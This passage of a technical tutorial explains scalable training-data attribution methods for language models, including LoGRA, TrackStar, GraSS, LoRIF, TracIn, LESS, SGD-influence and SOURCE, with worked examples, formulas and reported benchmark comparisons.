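The gradients $a=(3,1,0,2)$ and $b=(2,0,1,2)$ have a dot product of 10. We can estimate it by giving the four positions random signs, adding up each gradient's entries with those signs, and multiplying the two sums. The signs + + − + give sums of 3 + 1 − 0 + 2 = 6 and 2 + 0 − 1 + 2 = 3, whose product is 18. The signs + − + − give sums of 0 and 1, whose product is 0. The average of the two products is 9, close to the true value. The dot product of the shorter vectors (6, 0) and (3, 1), each divided by $\sqrt2$, gives the same estimate, so we can store these instead of the full gradients.

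We were lucky with the signs. If we had averaged the 0 with the product from the pattern + + + −, which is 2, the estimate would have been 1. The average over all 16 patterns is exactly 10, but individual estimates vary a lot. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patterns used. The number needed for a given accuracy hardly depends on how many entries the original vectors have, so the method saves a great deal when there are billions of entries, though nothing when there are only four.

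The noise can still hide weak relationships. With 4,096 random sums per gradient, the typical error in the cosine between two unrelated gradients is 1/64, or about 0.016. With 65,536 sums, it is about 0.004, which is still too large to distinguish a true cosine of 0.001 from zero. This drop in error helps explain why longer compressed gradients usually give more accurate attribution.

If $P$ is the random matrix that does the shortening, the compressed influence function is

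$$I(i,q)\approx\frac1n\,(Pg_q)^\top\big(PHP^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}(Pg_i)$$

where $g_q$ and $g_i$ are the gradients of the query and the training example. The curvature matrix is now small enough to invert directly. However, the usual mathematical guarantee for random projection, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, covers only distances between the original vectors. As Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, point out, this doesn't fully justify using the projected gradients with an inverse curvature matrix. The case for doing so is mainly empirical.

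### LoGRA

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the random matrix needed to compute 4,096 random sums would itself take up 128 terabytes. LoGRA, developed by Choe and colleagues, reduces this to about 1 gigabyte by using the structure of each layer.

If token $t$ has inputs $a_t$ and error signals $s_t$, the gradient of the layer's weights is the sum of the products $s_ta_t^\top$. LoGRA shortens the two vectors separately:

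$$P_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_t s_ta_t^\top\Big)P_{\text{in}}^\top=\sum_t\,(P_{\text{out}}s_t)\,(P_{\text{in}}a_t)^\top$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, shortening each vector to 64 numbers gives a compressed gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two random matrices together have about 524,000 entries, whereas a single matrix acting on the whole gradient would have 69 billion. LoGRA never computes the full gradient, because the right-hand side uses only the short vectors.

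Choe and colleagues applied LoGRA to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a billion tokens of web text. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. At the reported speed of 4,696 tokens per second, one A100 GPU would take about 59 hours to compute and store them. LoGRA can then score 79,004 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC, which has to recompute the training gradients. By their estimate, EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU hours to compare 256 queries with the whole set. At LoGRA's speed, the same comparison would take less than two hours after the initial pass.

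This roughly 6,500-fold speedup is partly due to LoGRA's larger query batches. LoGRA processed 256 queries at a time and EK-FAC four. When both processed four at a time, LoGRA was about 130 times as fast. Compressing the query gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, would probably have narrowed the gap by letting EK-FAC reuse its work for many more queries. LoGRA would still have the advantage that a new query doesn't require a new pass through the training data.

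In tests on two image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGRA was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than gradient dot products or a comparison of internal representations. Choe and colleagues also tried replacing the random matrices with the main directions of each layer's inputs and error signals. This improved the results for the image classifiers but not for GPT-2, so they used random matrices for the larger models.

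Storage limited the experiment more than computation did. At the same rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3 would require more than 50 petabytes.

### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did cover a full pretraining set, with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, projects gradients in the same two-sided way as LoGRA and adds several corrections. It processes training examples and queries identically:

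1. Compute the gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings, and divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters during training, already keeps a running estimate of the squared size $V$.
2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ measures how the projected gradients vary together. Applying the square root to both sides has the same effect as putting $R^{-1}$ between them.
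4. Divide the vector by its length.

Before the last step, the vector for example $z$ is

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\sqrt V}$$

and the score is the cosine between the vectors of the training example and the query. The first step reduces the influence of a few parameters with very large gradients, and it has to come before projection, which mixes all the parameters together.

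The matrix $R$ is a weighted average of two matrices, one computed from training gradients and the other from query gradients. The queries in the experiments shared templates such as "is located in the following country". Without the query matrix, passages that resembled the template ranked highly for many queries. Giving the query matrix a weight of 0.9 or 0.99 downweights the directions that all the queries share. A different kind of query needs a new $R$, but the stored projected gradients remain usable.

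Dividing gradients by their length matters because long or unusual passages often have large gradients and would otherwise rank highly for every query. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method with 5,415 factual queries and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They took the ten highest-ranked sentences for each query, trained the model for one extra step on each separately, and recorded the average rise in the probability of the correct answer. The plain dot product of projected gradients gave a rise of 0.35 percentage points, and normalising the lengths increased this to 0.65. Adding a curvature matrix from the training data raised it to 0.85, the optimiser correction to 0.87, and mixing in the query matrix to 0.90. Most of the gain came from normalisation and some form of curvature correction.

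However, normalisation discards the length of each gradient. Two training examples whose gradients point the same way get the same score even if one gradient is 100 times as long, although the longer one should have more influence. The scores are useful for ranking passages but no longer estimate the change in the query's loss. This may be why TrackStar predicts the effects of retraining less accurately than LoGRA. *LoRIF* compared the two on GPT-2 small with equal storage and reported an LDS of 0.26 for TrackStar and 0.31 for LoGRA.

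TrackStar's index for the full pretraining set takes up 87 terabytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte per passage. For the model with 8 billion parameters, longer compressed gradients kept improving accuracy until Chang and colleagues ran out of memory.

### GraSS

The methods so far multiply gradients by dense random matrices. GraSS saves time by ignoring most of the gradient. It first keeps a subset of the entries, chosen at random or by an optimisation designed to preserve the dot products between gradients. It then multiplies each remaining entry by a random sign and adds it to one randomly chosen position in a shorter vector. This takes one addition per entry, however long the shorter vector is, and entries equal to zero need no work.

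FactGraSS, a variant for fully connected layers, drops entries from the layer's inputs and error signals before multiplying them. Like LoGRA, it avoids computing the full gradient.

Hu and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy. For an image classifier, GraSS had an LDS of 0.45, compared with 0.48 for a standard fast random projection, and took 0.4 seconds instead of 82. For a music-generating model, the LDS fell from 0.40 to 0.34, and the time fell from 270 seconds to under 3. Keeping a random subset of entries without the second step gave an LDS of only 0.15 on the music model, so ignoring most of the gradient is much riskier for some networks than for others. On GPT-2 small, FactGraSS matched LoGRA's LDS of about 0.23 in less than a third of the compression time.

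The gain for a complete system is much smaller. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FactGraSS compressed 73,811 tokens per second, compared with 26,863 for LoGRA. But compression took only about 27% of LoGRA's preparation time, and most of the rest was spent computing the data to be compressed, so the whole preparation stage was only about 17% faster with FactGraSS. FactGraSS also stores as many numbers per example as LoGRA, so it does not solve the storage problem.

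### LoRIF

LoRIF compresses LoGRA's output a second time. A compressed gradient for one layer is a matrix, such as 64 × 64, and LoRIF approximates it as the product of one column and one row. Storing the column and row takes 64 + 64 = 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Adding more products makes the approximation more accurate but takes more space. The number of products is the approximation's rank.

In GPT-2 small, a single product captures only 30% to 38% of the compressed gradient's squared size, depending on the type of layer. In Apertus-70B, the figures are 55% and 74%. LoRIF compensates for this rough approximation by starting from larger matrices. Doubling both sides of the matrix quadruples the number of random sums but only doubles the storage. For a fixed amount of storage, larger matrices improved accuracy more than a higher rank did.

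Larger matrices make the curvature harder to handle. In GPT-2 small's biggest layers, LoRIF's most accurate settings use about 150,000 random sums, and the curvature matrix for one such layer would take up more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions $v_j$ in which the training gradients vary most. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared size of the training gradients along $v_j$, the influence is proportional to

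$$\frac1\lambda\Big[g_q^\top g_i-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\,\big(v_j^\top g_q\big)\big(v_j^\top g_i\big)\Big]$$

where $g_q$ and $g_i$ are now compressed gradients. The formula starts from the plain dot product and subtracts most of the part that lies in the steep directions. It therefore keeps the flat directions, which Arnoldi iteration discards.

The next table compares the methods on GPT-2 small and the full Wikipedia set. Storage is in GiB, each slightly more than a gigabyte.

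| Method | Preparation | Storage | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB (no gradients) | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, large | 37 min | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.31 |
| TrackStar, large | – | 575 GiB | 241 s | 0.26 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.34 |
| LoGRA, medium | 19 min | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 48 min | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.21 |

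At an LDS of 0.21, LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGRA's storage and half the time per batch of queries. LoRIF's most accurate setting is more accurate than LoGRA but takes longer to prepare and to answer queries. EK-FAC is the most accurate, so all the methods that store compressed gradients give up some accuracy for speed. FactGraSS reached an LDS of 0.10 when limited to the same 17 GiB as LoRIF.

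Taking plain dot products of LoGRA's stored gradients, without the curvature matrix, lowered the LDS from 0.31 to 0.06. Storing LoRIF's larger matrices in full instead of at rank 1 raised the LDS from 0.21 to 0.35 but increased storage from 17 to 2,298 GiB.

On OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, *LoRIF* tests the methods by taking one extra training step on their top-ranked examples instead of retraining. LoRIF's examples raised the probability of the query's answer by 0.99 percentage points, compared with 0.55 for LoGRA's, even though LoRIF used less than half the storage. This test covers only top-ranked examples, but on GPT-2 small its results agreed well with LDS across the gradient-based methods.

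Preparation took 72 hours for LoRIF and 68 for LoGRA. Computing and storing a gradient for each of the 2.2 million training examples took nearly all of that time, and none of these compression methods avoids this step. Each example had at most 1,024 tokens, so at the same speed one GPU would need at least 30,000 hours to process a trillion tokens.

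## TracIn and gradient similarity without a Hessian

TracIn, proposed by Garima and colleagues, estimates how much each training example changed a query's loss during a single training run, without estimating curvature. At each step, it uses the gradients of the example's loss and the query's loss to estimate how much the query's loss fell. Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters directly against the example's gradient, so that gradient is enough to work out the update. Curvature affects how later steps preserve or undo the update, but TracIn ignores this effect.

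Ignoring curvature makes predictions of retraining results less accurate, as LoGRA's sharp drop in accuracy without its curvature matrix showed.

### From a single step to saved checkpoints

Suppose step $t$ uses a single example $z_t$ and moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The ideal TracIn score of example $i$ is

$$T(i,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z_i}\big[L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

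The scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss because the intermediate losses cancel. This version assumes that each step uses one example, and it requires either knowing the query during training or saving the parameters after every step.

The next version replaces the measured fall in loss with an estimate. Over a short step, the query's loss changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters. Plain gradient descent changes them by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, so

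$$L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$$

The score is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, because a step that lowers the training example's loss then lowers the query's too. This also assumes small steps and plain gradient descent.

Most training uses batches of $b$ examples, and there is no obvious way to divide a measured fall in loss among them. We can divide the gradient-based estimate because the batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so each example gets $1/b$ of its own gradient product. This assumes that the effects of examples in a batch are additive.

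Computing these products at every step would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead:

$$T_{\mathrm{CP}}(i,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\,\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_j})^\top\nabla L(z_i,\theta_{t_j})$$

The formula assumes that training uses each example once between consecutive checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant over that interval. It also assumes that an example's gradient at the checkpoint is close to its gradient when training used it. The formula omits the factor $1/b$, which doesn't affect the ranking. Each checkpoint requires another gradient for every training example and query, so ten checkpoints take ten times as much gradient computation as one.

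### A run of two steps

For example, a model has one parameter that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and a loss of half the squared error. It trains on a target of 2 and then on a target of 10, and the query's target is 4.

| Training example | Parameter | Query's loss | True fall | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 8 to 7.22 | 0.78 | 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.2 to 1.18 | 7.22 to 3.98 | 3.24 | 0.1 × 9.8 × 3.8 = 3.72 |

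The actual falls in the query's loss add up to 4.02, but the products add up to 4.52. The products overstate the fall because, like influence functions, they follow the tangent to the query's loss. For this loss, the error is half the square of the distance the parameter moves. The second step is just under five times as long as the first, so its error is 24 times as large.

If the only checkpoint is from the end of the run, the scores are 0.23 and 2.49. Their order is still right, but their total is about a third too low because both gradients have shrunk by then.

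Leave-one-out retraining gives a very different result if each model trains to convergence. The full model then predicts 6, with a loss of 2 on the query. Without the 10, it predicts 2 and the loss is still 2, so the 10 has an influence of zero. Without the 2, it predicts 10 and the loss rises to 18. TracIn attributes most of the loss reduction to the 10 because that example did most to move the prediction towards 4 in this short run.

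### Tests on digits and photographs

Garima and colleagues tested the gradient approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, they compared the actual change in loss at each training step with the change predicted from the gradient products. The correlation was 0.978, so the steps were short enough for the approximation to work well. But they compared only the total for each batch, so they didn't test how the formula divides that total among the examples.

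"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" also compared the checkpoint scores with scores computed at every training step. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the every-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did. Gradients are tiny after a network has converged, so late checkpoints add little. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

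The main comparison of TracIn with other methods was a search for deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. The figure was below 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method based on the network's final representations.

This result doesn't show that TracIn beats influence functions in general. The Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation, so Garima and colleagues used only the last layer for the influence function. They also restricted TracIn to the last layer, but used checkpoints from throughout training. By the end, the network fitted 99.6% of the training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so the examples it fitted had small gradients. The earlier checkpoints were saved before the network had fitted so many wrong labels, which may explain much of TracIn's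 advantage. On the digits, where both methods used every layer, TracIn again found more of the wrong labels.

### Credit for duplicates

Garima and colleagues gave duplicates as one reason for assigning credit based on the actual training run. Suppose the model in the two-step example trains on ten copies of the number 4 instead, with the same query. The query's loss falls from 8 to 0.97, and ideal TracIn divides the fall of 7.03 among the copies. Removing any one copy and repeating the run raises the loss by only 0.23, so the ten leave-one-out influences add up to 2.3. Removing all ten raises it by 7.03, so in this example TracIn's total is exactly right for the group and the leave-one-out total is much too small.

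Suppose training then continues with 40 more copies of the number from another source. The first ten copies still get a credit of 7.03, although training without them would raise the final loss by less than 0.002. TracIn credits the examples that lowered the loss first, even if later ones would have done the same.

The credit also depends on the order of the copies. In the run of ten, the first copy gets 1.52 and the last gets 0.23. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in practice the scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude. The checkpoint version computes every example's gradient at the same parameters, so identical examples get identical scores.

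### Large gradients and cosine similarity

In TracIn, examples with very large gradients, which are often misclassified, get extreme scores for many unrelated queries. This problem led Chang and colleagues to normalise gradients in TrackStar. When Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to a classifier of Wikipedia articles, they had to filter misclassified examples out of the results to see a clear pattern.

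Influence functions have the same problem. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that the examples they rank highest are often atypical or misclassified, and otherwise unrelated to the query. To correct for this, it divides each score by the estimated size of the change that the training example makes to the parameters. Conversely, examples that the model predicts confidently get low scores because their gradients are small, even if they shaped the prediction earlier in training.

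Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a simple repair, which is to divide both gradients by their lengths at every checkpoint. The dot product then becomes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$T_{\cos}(i,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_j}),\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_{t_j})\big)$$

Dividing by the length of the query's gradient stops checkpoints where the query's loss was high from dominating the sum, but it doesn't change the ranking of training examples at any single checkpoint.

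Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model predicted for the query. It did for 99.6% of queries on average when examples were ranked by cosine similarity, 70.1% with the dot product and 37.2% with influence functions. In a harder test, they randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a model on the merged classes, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the query's original class. It did 75.3% of the time with cosine similarity and 40.3% with the dot product.

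These tests measure whether an explanation looks sensible to a user. An accurate influence estimate could fail them, since the training examples that most affect a prediction may belong to another class. In Koh and Liang's experiments, for instance, some photographs of dogs helped a model recognise a fish.

The cosine also discards the gradients' lengths, as it does in TrackStar. The model in the two-step run has only one parameter, so both training examples have a cosine of 1 with the query, although the 10 lowered the loss about four times as much as the 2.

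### Which layer to use

To save computation, researchers often use gradients from only part of the network, usually the last layer. For one input to a fully connected layer, the gradient is the product of the error signal $s$ and the layer's input $a$, so the dot product of two gradients splits into two parts:

$$\big(s_q^\top s_i\big)\big(a_q^\top a_i\big)$$

In the last layer, the score therefore depends on how similar the model's errors and final representations are for the two examples.

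Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a poor choice because many examples use the same parameters there and push them in opposing directions. The gradients are large but mostly cancel out, so many examples get large scores even though the parameters barely move. They measure this cancellation by dividing the total length of the individual gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate, by the distance the parameters moved. In a small classifier of news articles, the 102 bias parameters (constants added to a layer's outputs) received slightly more total gradient than the 21,120 weights outside the word embeddings, but moved only about a sixth as far. They therefore leave biases out of the influence calculation.

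They then removed the examples that TracIn ranked as most helpful or most harmful to a query and retrained the model. The table shows the average change in the model's score for the correct class. The score should fall when helpful examples are removed and rise when harmful ones are.

| Gradients used | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples removed | Harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
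| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Gradients from the first layer alone worked about as well as gradients from the whole network, and much better than those from the last layer. In a language model, the first layer holds the word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each word. A text's gradient is zero for the embedding of any word it doesn't contain, so only words that appear in both the query and the training example contribute to the score, which makes it fast to compute.

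Such a score captures more than keyword matching, because the gradient for a word passes through all the layers above and so depends on how the sentence uses the word. Yeh and colleagues compared sentences containing "not" and found a clearly positive product when two sentences used it for similar negations, and a product near zero when one used it in "not only". In a test on BERT with the same news data, removing the examples that this method ranked as helpful lowered the correct class's score by 0.166 on average. A baseline that combined keyword matching with the similarity of the model's errors lowered it by 0.090, and last-layer TracIn by 0.021. Texts that share no meaningful words can still get a score through punctuation and the start and end markers.

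*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) disputes the general rule. Vitel and Chhabra added wrong labels to eight language tasks, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence, and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer hardly predicted the retrained model's accuracy. Word embeddings were the best choice for TracIn on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest of the four models, but early and middle attention layers were usually better on the larger ones. On Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

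The last layer usually performed worst when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores. They then tried voting, in which each validation example and layer gives the most votes to the training examples with the lowest influence. On Mistral 7B, this moved last-layer TracIn from twelfth place to joint first among the combinations they tested, so its poor performance was partly due to a few large scores dominating the average. The best layer may also depend on the purpose, since Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that harm a whole task, while Yeh and colleagues looked for those that affect a single prediction.

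Using every layer can also give poor results. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, paraphrased 988 training examples and tested whether gradient cosines could pick out each original from five candidates. With the full gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, accuracy was 99.3%. When the model wrote its own answers to the paraphrased prompts, accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Some individual components did slightly better, at around 26%. The method may not be the only reason for the low accuracy, because the model's answer to a prompt may depend little on the one training example with a similar prompt.

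### Choosing fine-tuning data with LESS

The checkpoint formula can also score examples that the model never trained on, since it estimates how a training step on an example would change the query's loss. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to choose data for instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. The queries are a few examples of the desired task, and the method picks the 5% of candidates that should most reduce the loss on those queries.

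Language models rarely train with plain gradient descent. Most use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. This can change even the sign of a score. Suppose a training example has the gradient (10, 0.1), and these are also the typical gradient sizes for the two parameters. Ignoring Adam's running average of earlier gradients, the update is proportional to (1, 1). For a query with the gradient (1, −2), the plain dot product is +9.8, which suggests that the example helps, but the product with Adam's update is −1. Xia and colleagues therefore replace the training example's gradient with its Adam update Γ and keep the query's ordinary gradient:

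$$\mathrm{LESS}(i,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar\eta_j\cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_j),\,\Gamma(z_i,\theta_j)\big)$$

Here $\bar\eta_j$ is the average learning rate during pass $j$ through the data.

The checkpoints and Adam's running averages depend on the training data, which hasn't been selected yet. Xia and colleagues therefore first train for four passes on a random 5% of the candidates and save a checkpoint after each pass. They use low-rank fine-tuning and random projection to shorten each gradient to 8,192 numbers. For 270,000 candidates, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU. Choosing data for a new task then took less than a minute.

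The cosine is essential here because an answer's gradient is the average over its tokens, and longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, so the dot product favors short answers. For BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the answers selected by dot product averaged 19 tokens, compared with 101 for cosine and 105 for random selection. Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, scored 37.4 after training on the examples selected by dot product, 41.5 with cosine, and 38.9 with random selection.

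The adjustment for Adam matters less. In a separate comparison across three benchmarks, the average score was 50.5 with Adam updates, 49.7 with ordinary gradients and 46.0 with random selection. Using all four checkpoints instead of one raised the average from 47.8 to 49.3.

LESS beat random selection in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, and in five of them it also beat training on the full data set. For a Bengali question about a passage of text, keyword matching picked Bengali examples of other tasks, while LESS picked an English example of the same kind of task. But LESS scores each candidate separately, so it counts two copies of a useful example as twice as helpful as one, which Xia and colleagues list as a limitation. Scoring examples separately lets TracIn give credit to duplicates, but it is a drawback when choosing new data.

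A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, sorted candidates into ten groups by their similarity to the queries and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. When they measured similarity with LESS's gradients, more similar groups reliably gave a lower loss on the queries. They found little or no such pattern with two methods that compared texts by their internal representations in a language model. Yet one of these methods, which used an off-the-shelf text encoder, gave better results than LESS on four of the five tasks when the model was trained on the most similar group, despite a much higher loss.

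LESS did better when Nayak and colleagues selected 500 to 10,000 examples from the whole pool, and it clearly led on three of the five tasks. Random selection became more competitive as the number of examples grew. With a different candidate pool, the two representation methods matched or beat LESS on the tasks, although LESS's gradients still predicted the loss well.

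## Following the whole training run

TracIn scores a training step by its immediate effect on the query. But each later update depends on the current parameters, so a change made early in training may have almost disappeared or grown by the end. To estimate what the final model would have been without an example, we have to track how removing it affects every later step.

In TracIn's two-step example, a model trains on a target of 2 and then on a target of 10, and the query's target is 4. Dropping the 2 leaves the parameter at 0 after the first step instead of 0.2. The second step then takes it to 1.0 instead of 1.18. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.18 because the model that skipped the 2 is further from the 10 and takes a slightly longer step towards it. The query's final loss is 4.5 instead of 3.98, a rise of 0.52.

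The gradient product for the 2 was 0.80. It's too high partly because it doesn't account for the shrinking gap, but mostly because it uses the query's gradient from the start of the run, when the loss was steeper.

### SGD-influence

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defined influence by comparing two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), ordinary training on random batches. Both runs have the same initial parameters, batches and learning rates, but the second leaves out example $i$.

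Let $d_t$ be the second run's parameters minus the first's at step $t$, and suppose that training uses the example only once, at step $s$, in a batch of $b$ examples. Only the first run moves against the example's gradient at that step, so afterwards

$$d_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_s)$$

From then on, the two runs see the same batches but compute gradients at different points. If the gap is small, their gradients differ by about $H_td_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. Each step therefore changes the gap to

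$$d_{t+1}\approx d_t-\eta_tH_td_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,d_t$$

Applying this to all the remaining steps and multiplying by the query's gradient at the end gives the estimate, called SGD-influence:

$$I(i,q)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_s)$$

If training uses an example several times, the example gets one such term for each use. In the two-step run, the curvature is 1 and only one step remains, so the product is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The estimate is 0.1 × (−2.82) × 0.9 × (−2) = 0.51. The small remaining error comes from approximating the query's loss by its tangent.

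The product matters much more in a long run. At a learning rate of 0.1, 100 further steps shrink a change to about 0.00003 of its original size in a direction with a curvature of 1, but only to 0.99 of it in a direction with a curvature of 0.001. Training therefore soon erases changes in sharp directions and preserves them in flat ones. If the curvature is −0.1, the change grows 2.7-fold.

If a training run stays at a minimum for a very long time and uses the same example repeatedly, the effects of all those uses add up to the influence function's estimate. This agrees with the theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

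Following $d_t$ forwards would take a separate pass for every training example. Hara and colleagues instead work backwards from $u$, the query's gradient at the end of training. At each earlier step, they take the dot product of $u$ with the gradient of each example in that step's batch, then replace $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$. One pass backwards through the run scores every training example for one query and takes a similar amount of computation to training. But it needs the parameters from every step, which take up about 5 terabytes for a 10,000-step run of GPT-2 small.

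They tested the estimates on three data sets, with 200 training examples at a time, and measured agreement by Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. The method beat influence functions in every case. For logistic regression, its tau averaged 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For networks with two layers of eight units, it averaged 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54. The method was therefore much less accurate for the networks than for logistic regression, even though the networks were tiny.

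In larger image classifiers, removing 10 to 100 images that the method flagged as harmful significantly lowered the error rate. Retracing only the last of 20 passes through the data worked about as well and needed a twentieth of the storage. However, the main test also removed the images only in the last pass, so it provides little evidence of how they affected the network earlier in training.

### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

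Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid storing the whole run by dividing it into a few segments. Their method, SOURCE, assumes that the average Hessian $\bar H_\ell$ and the example's average gradient $\bar g_\ell$ stay constant within segment $\ell$. If the segment has $K_\ell$ steps and an average learning rate of $\bar\eta_\ell$, the long product of Hessian terms becomes a matrix exponential:

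$$S_\ell=e^{-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell},\qquad r_\ell=\frac1n\,(I-S_\ell)\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the change in the parameters from leaving the example out of segment $\ell$, and $S_\ell$ describes how much of an earlier change remains after that segment. With three segments, the total change is $r_3+S_3r_2+S_3S_2r_1$. Multiplying this total by the query's gradient gives the influence.

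The formula also helps interpret damping. In a direction with curvature $h$, it multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta Kh})/h$. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is 1.0 when $h$ is 1, the same as the ordinary inverse, $1/h$. When $h$ is 0.001, the factor is 9.95, whereas the ordinary inverse is 1,000, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to respond fully in that flat direction. A damped inverse, $1/(h+\lambda)$, gives similar values of 0.91 and 9.90 if $\lambda$ is $1/(\bar\eta K)$, or 0.1. Damping therefore approximates the effect of training for a limited number of steps, and its size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

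Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function, because every checkpoint needs its own curvature estimate and training gradients. Averaging the parameters within each segment first reduces this to three times as much.

The table shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on FashionMNIST, with half of the data removed. The last column averages the scores from ten networks trained with different seeds.

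| Method | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra, an earlier method, uses the parameters from every step but treats all the Hessians as zero, so it assumes that a change to the parameters never shrinks or grows as training continues. It did worse than TracIn, which used only six checkpoints, so following the run in detail is of little use without the Hessians.

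SOURCE has a clearer advantage where influence functions work poorly. In two tests, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values and stopped training after three passes through the data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In two other tests, they trained a network first on some kinds of images and then on a different kind, such as photographs followed by paintings. SOURCE can estimate how the first stage affected the final model, whereas an influence function has to treat the two stages as a single data set.

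SOURCE estimates an average over random batch orders, as does the distributional approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, so it can't distinguish between two copies of an example in the same segment. Bae and colleagues also warn that gradients and Hessians may change drastically during the pretraining of a large language model. Using more segments would help, but it would require more computation.

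### Embeddings computed backwards

The Hessian product in SGD-influence doesn't depend on the query, so one can compute it once for each training example and reuse it. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) call the result a data value embedding, a vector $e_i$ whose dot product with any query's final gradient estimates the example's influence.

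To compute these vectors, they replace each batch's Hessian with a sum of products of its examples' gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ when training used it, at step $s$, and the learning rate absorbs the factor $1/b$, the embedding becomes

$$e_i=\eta_s\Big[g_i-\sum_{t>s}\;\sum_{z\in B_t}\big(g_z^\top g_i\big)\,e_z\Big]$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. Each later example subtracts from the embedding in proportion to how similar its gradient is. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early passage about quantum computing. If many similar passages follow, they teach the model the same things and the first passage loses influence. If few do, it keeps most of its influence. TracIn would give it the same credit in both cases.

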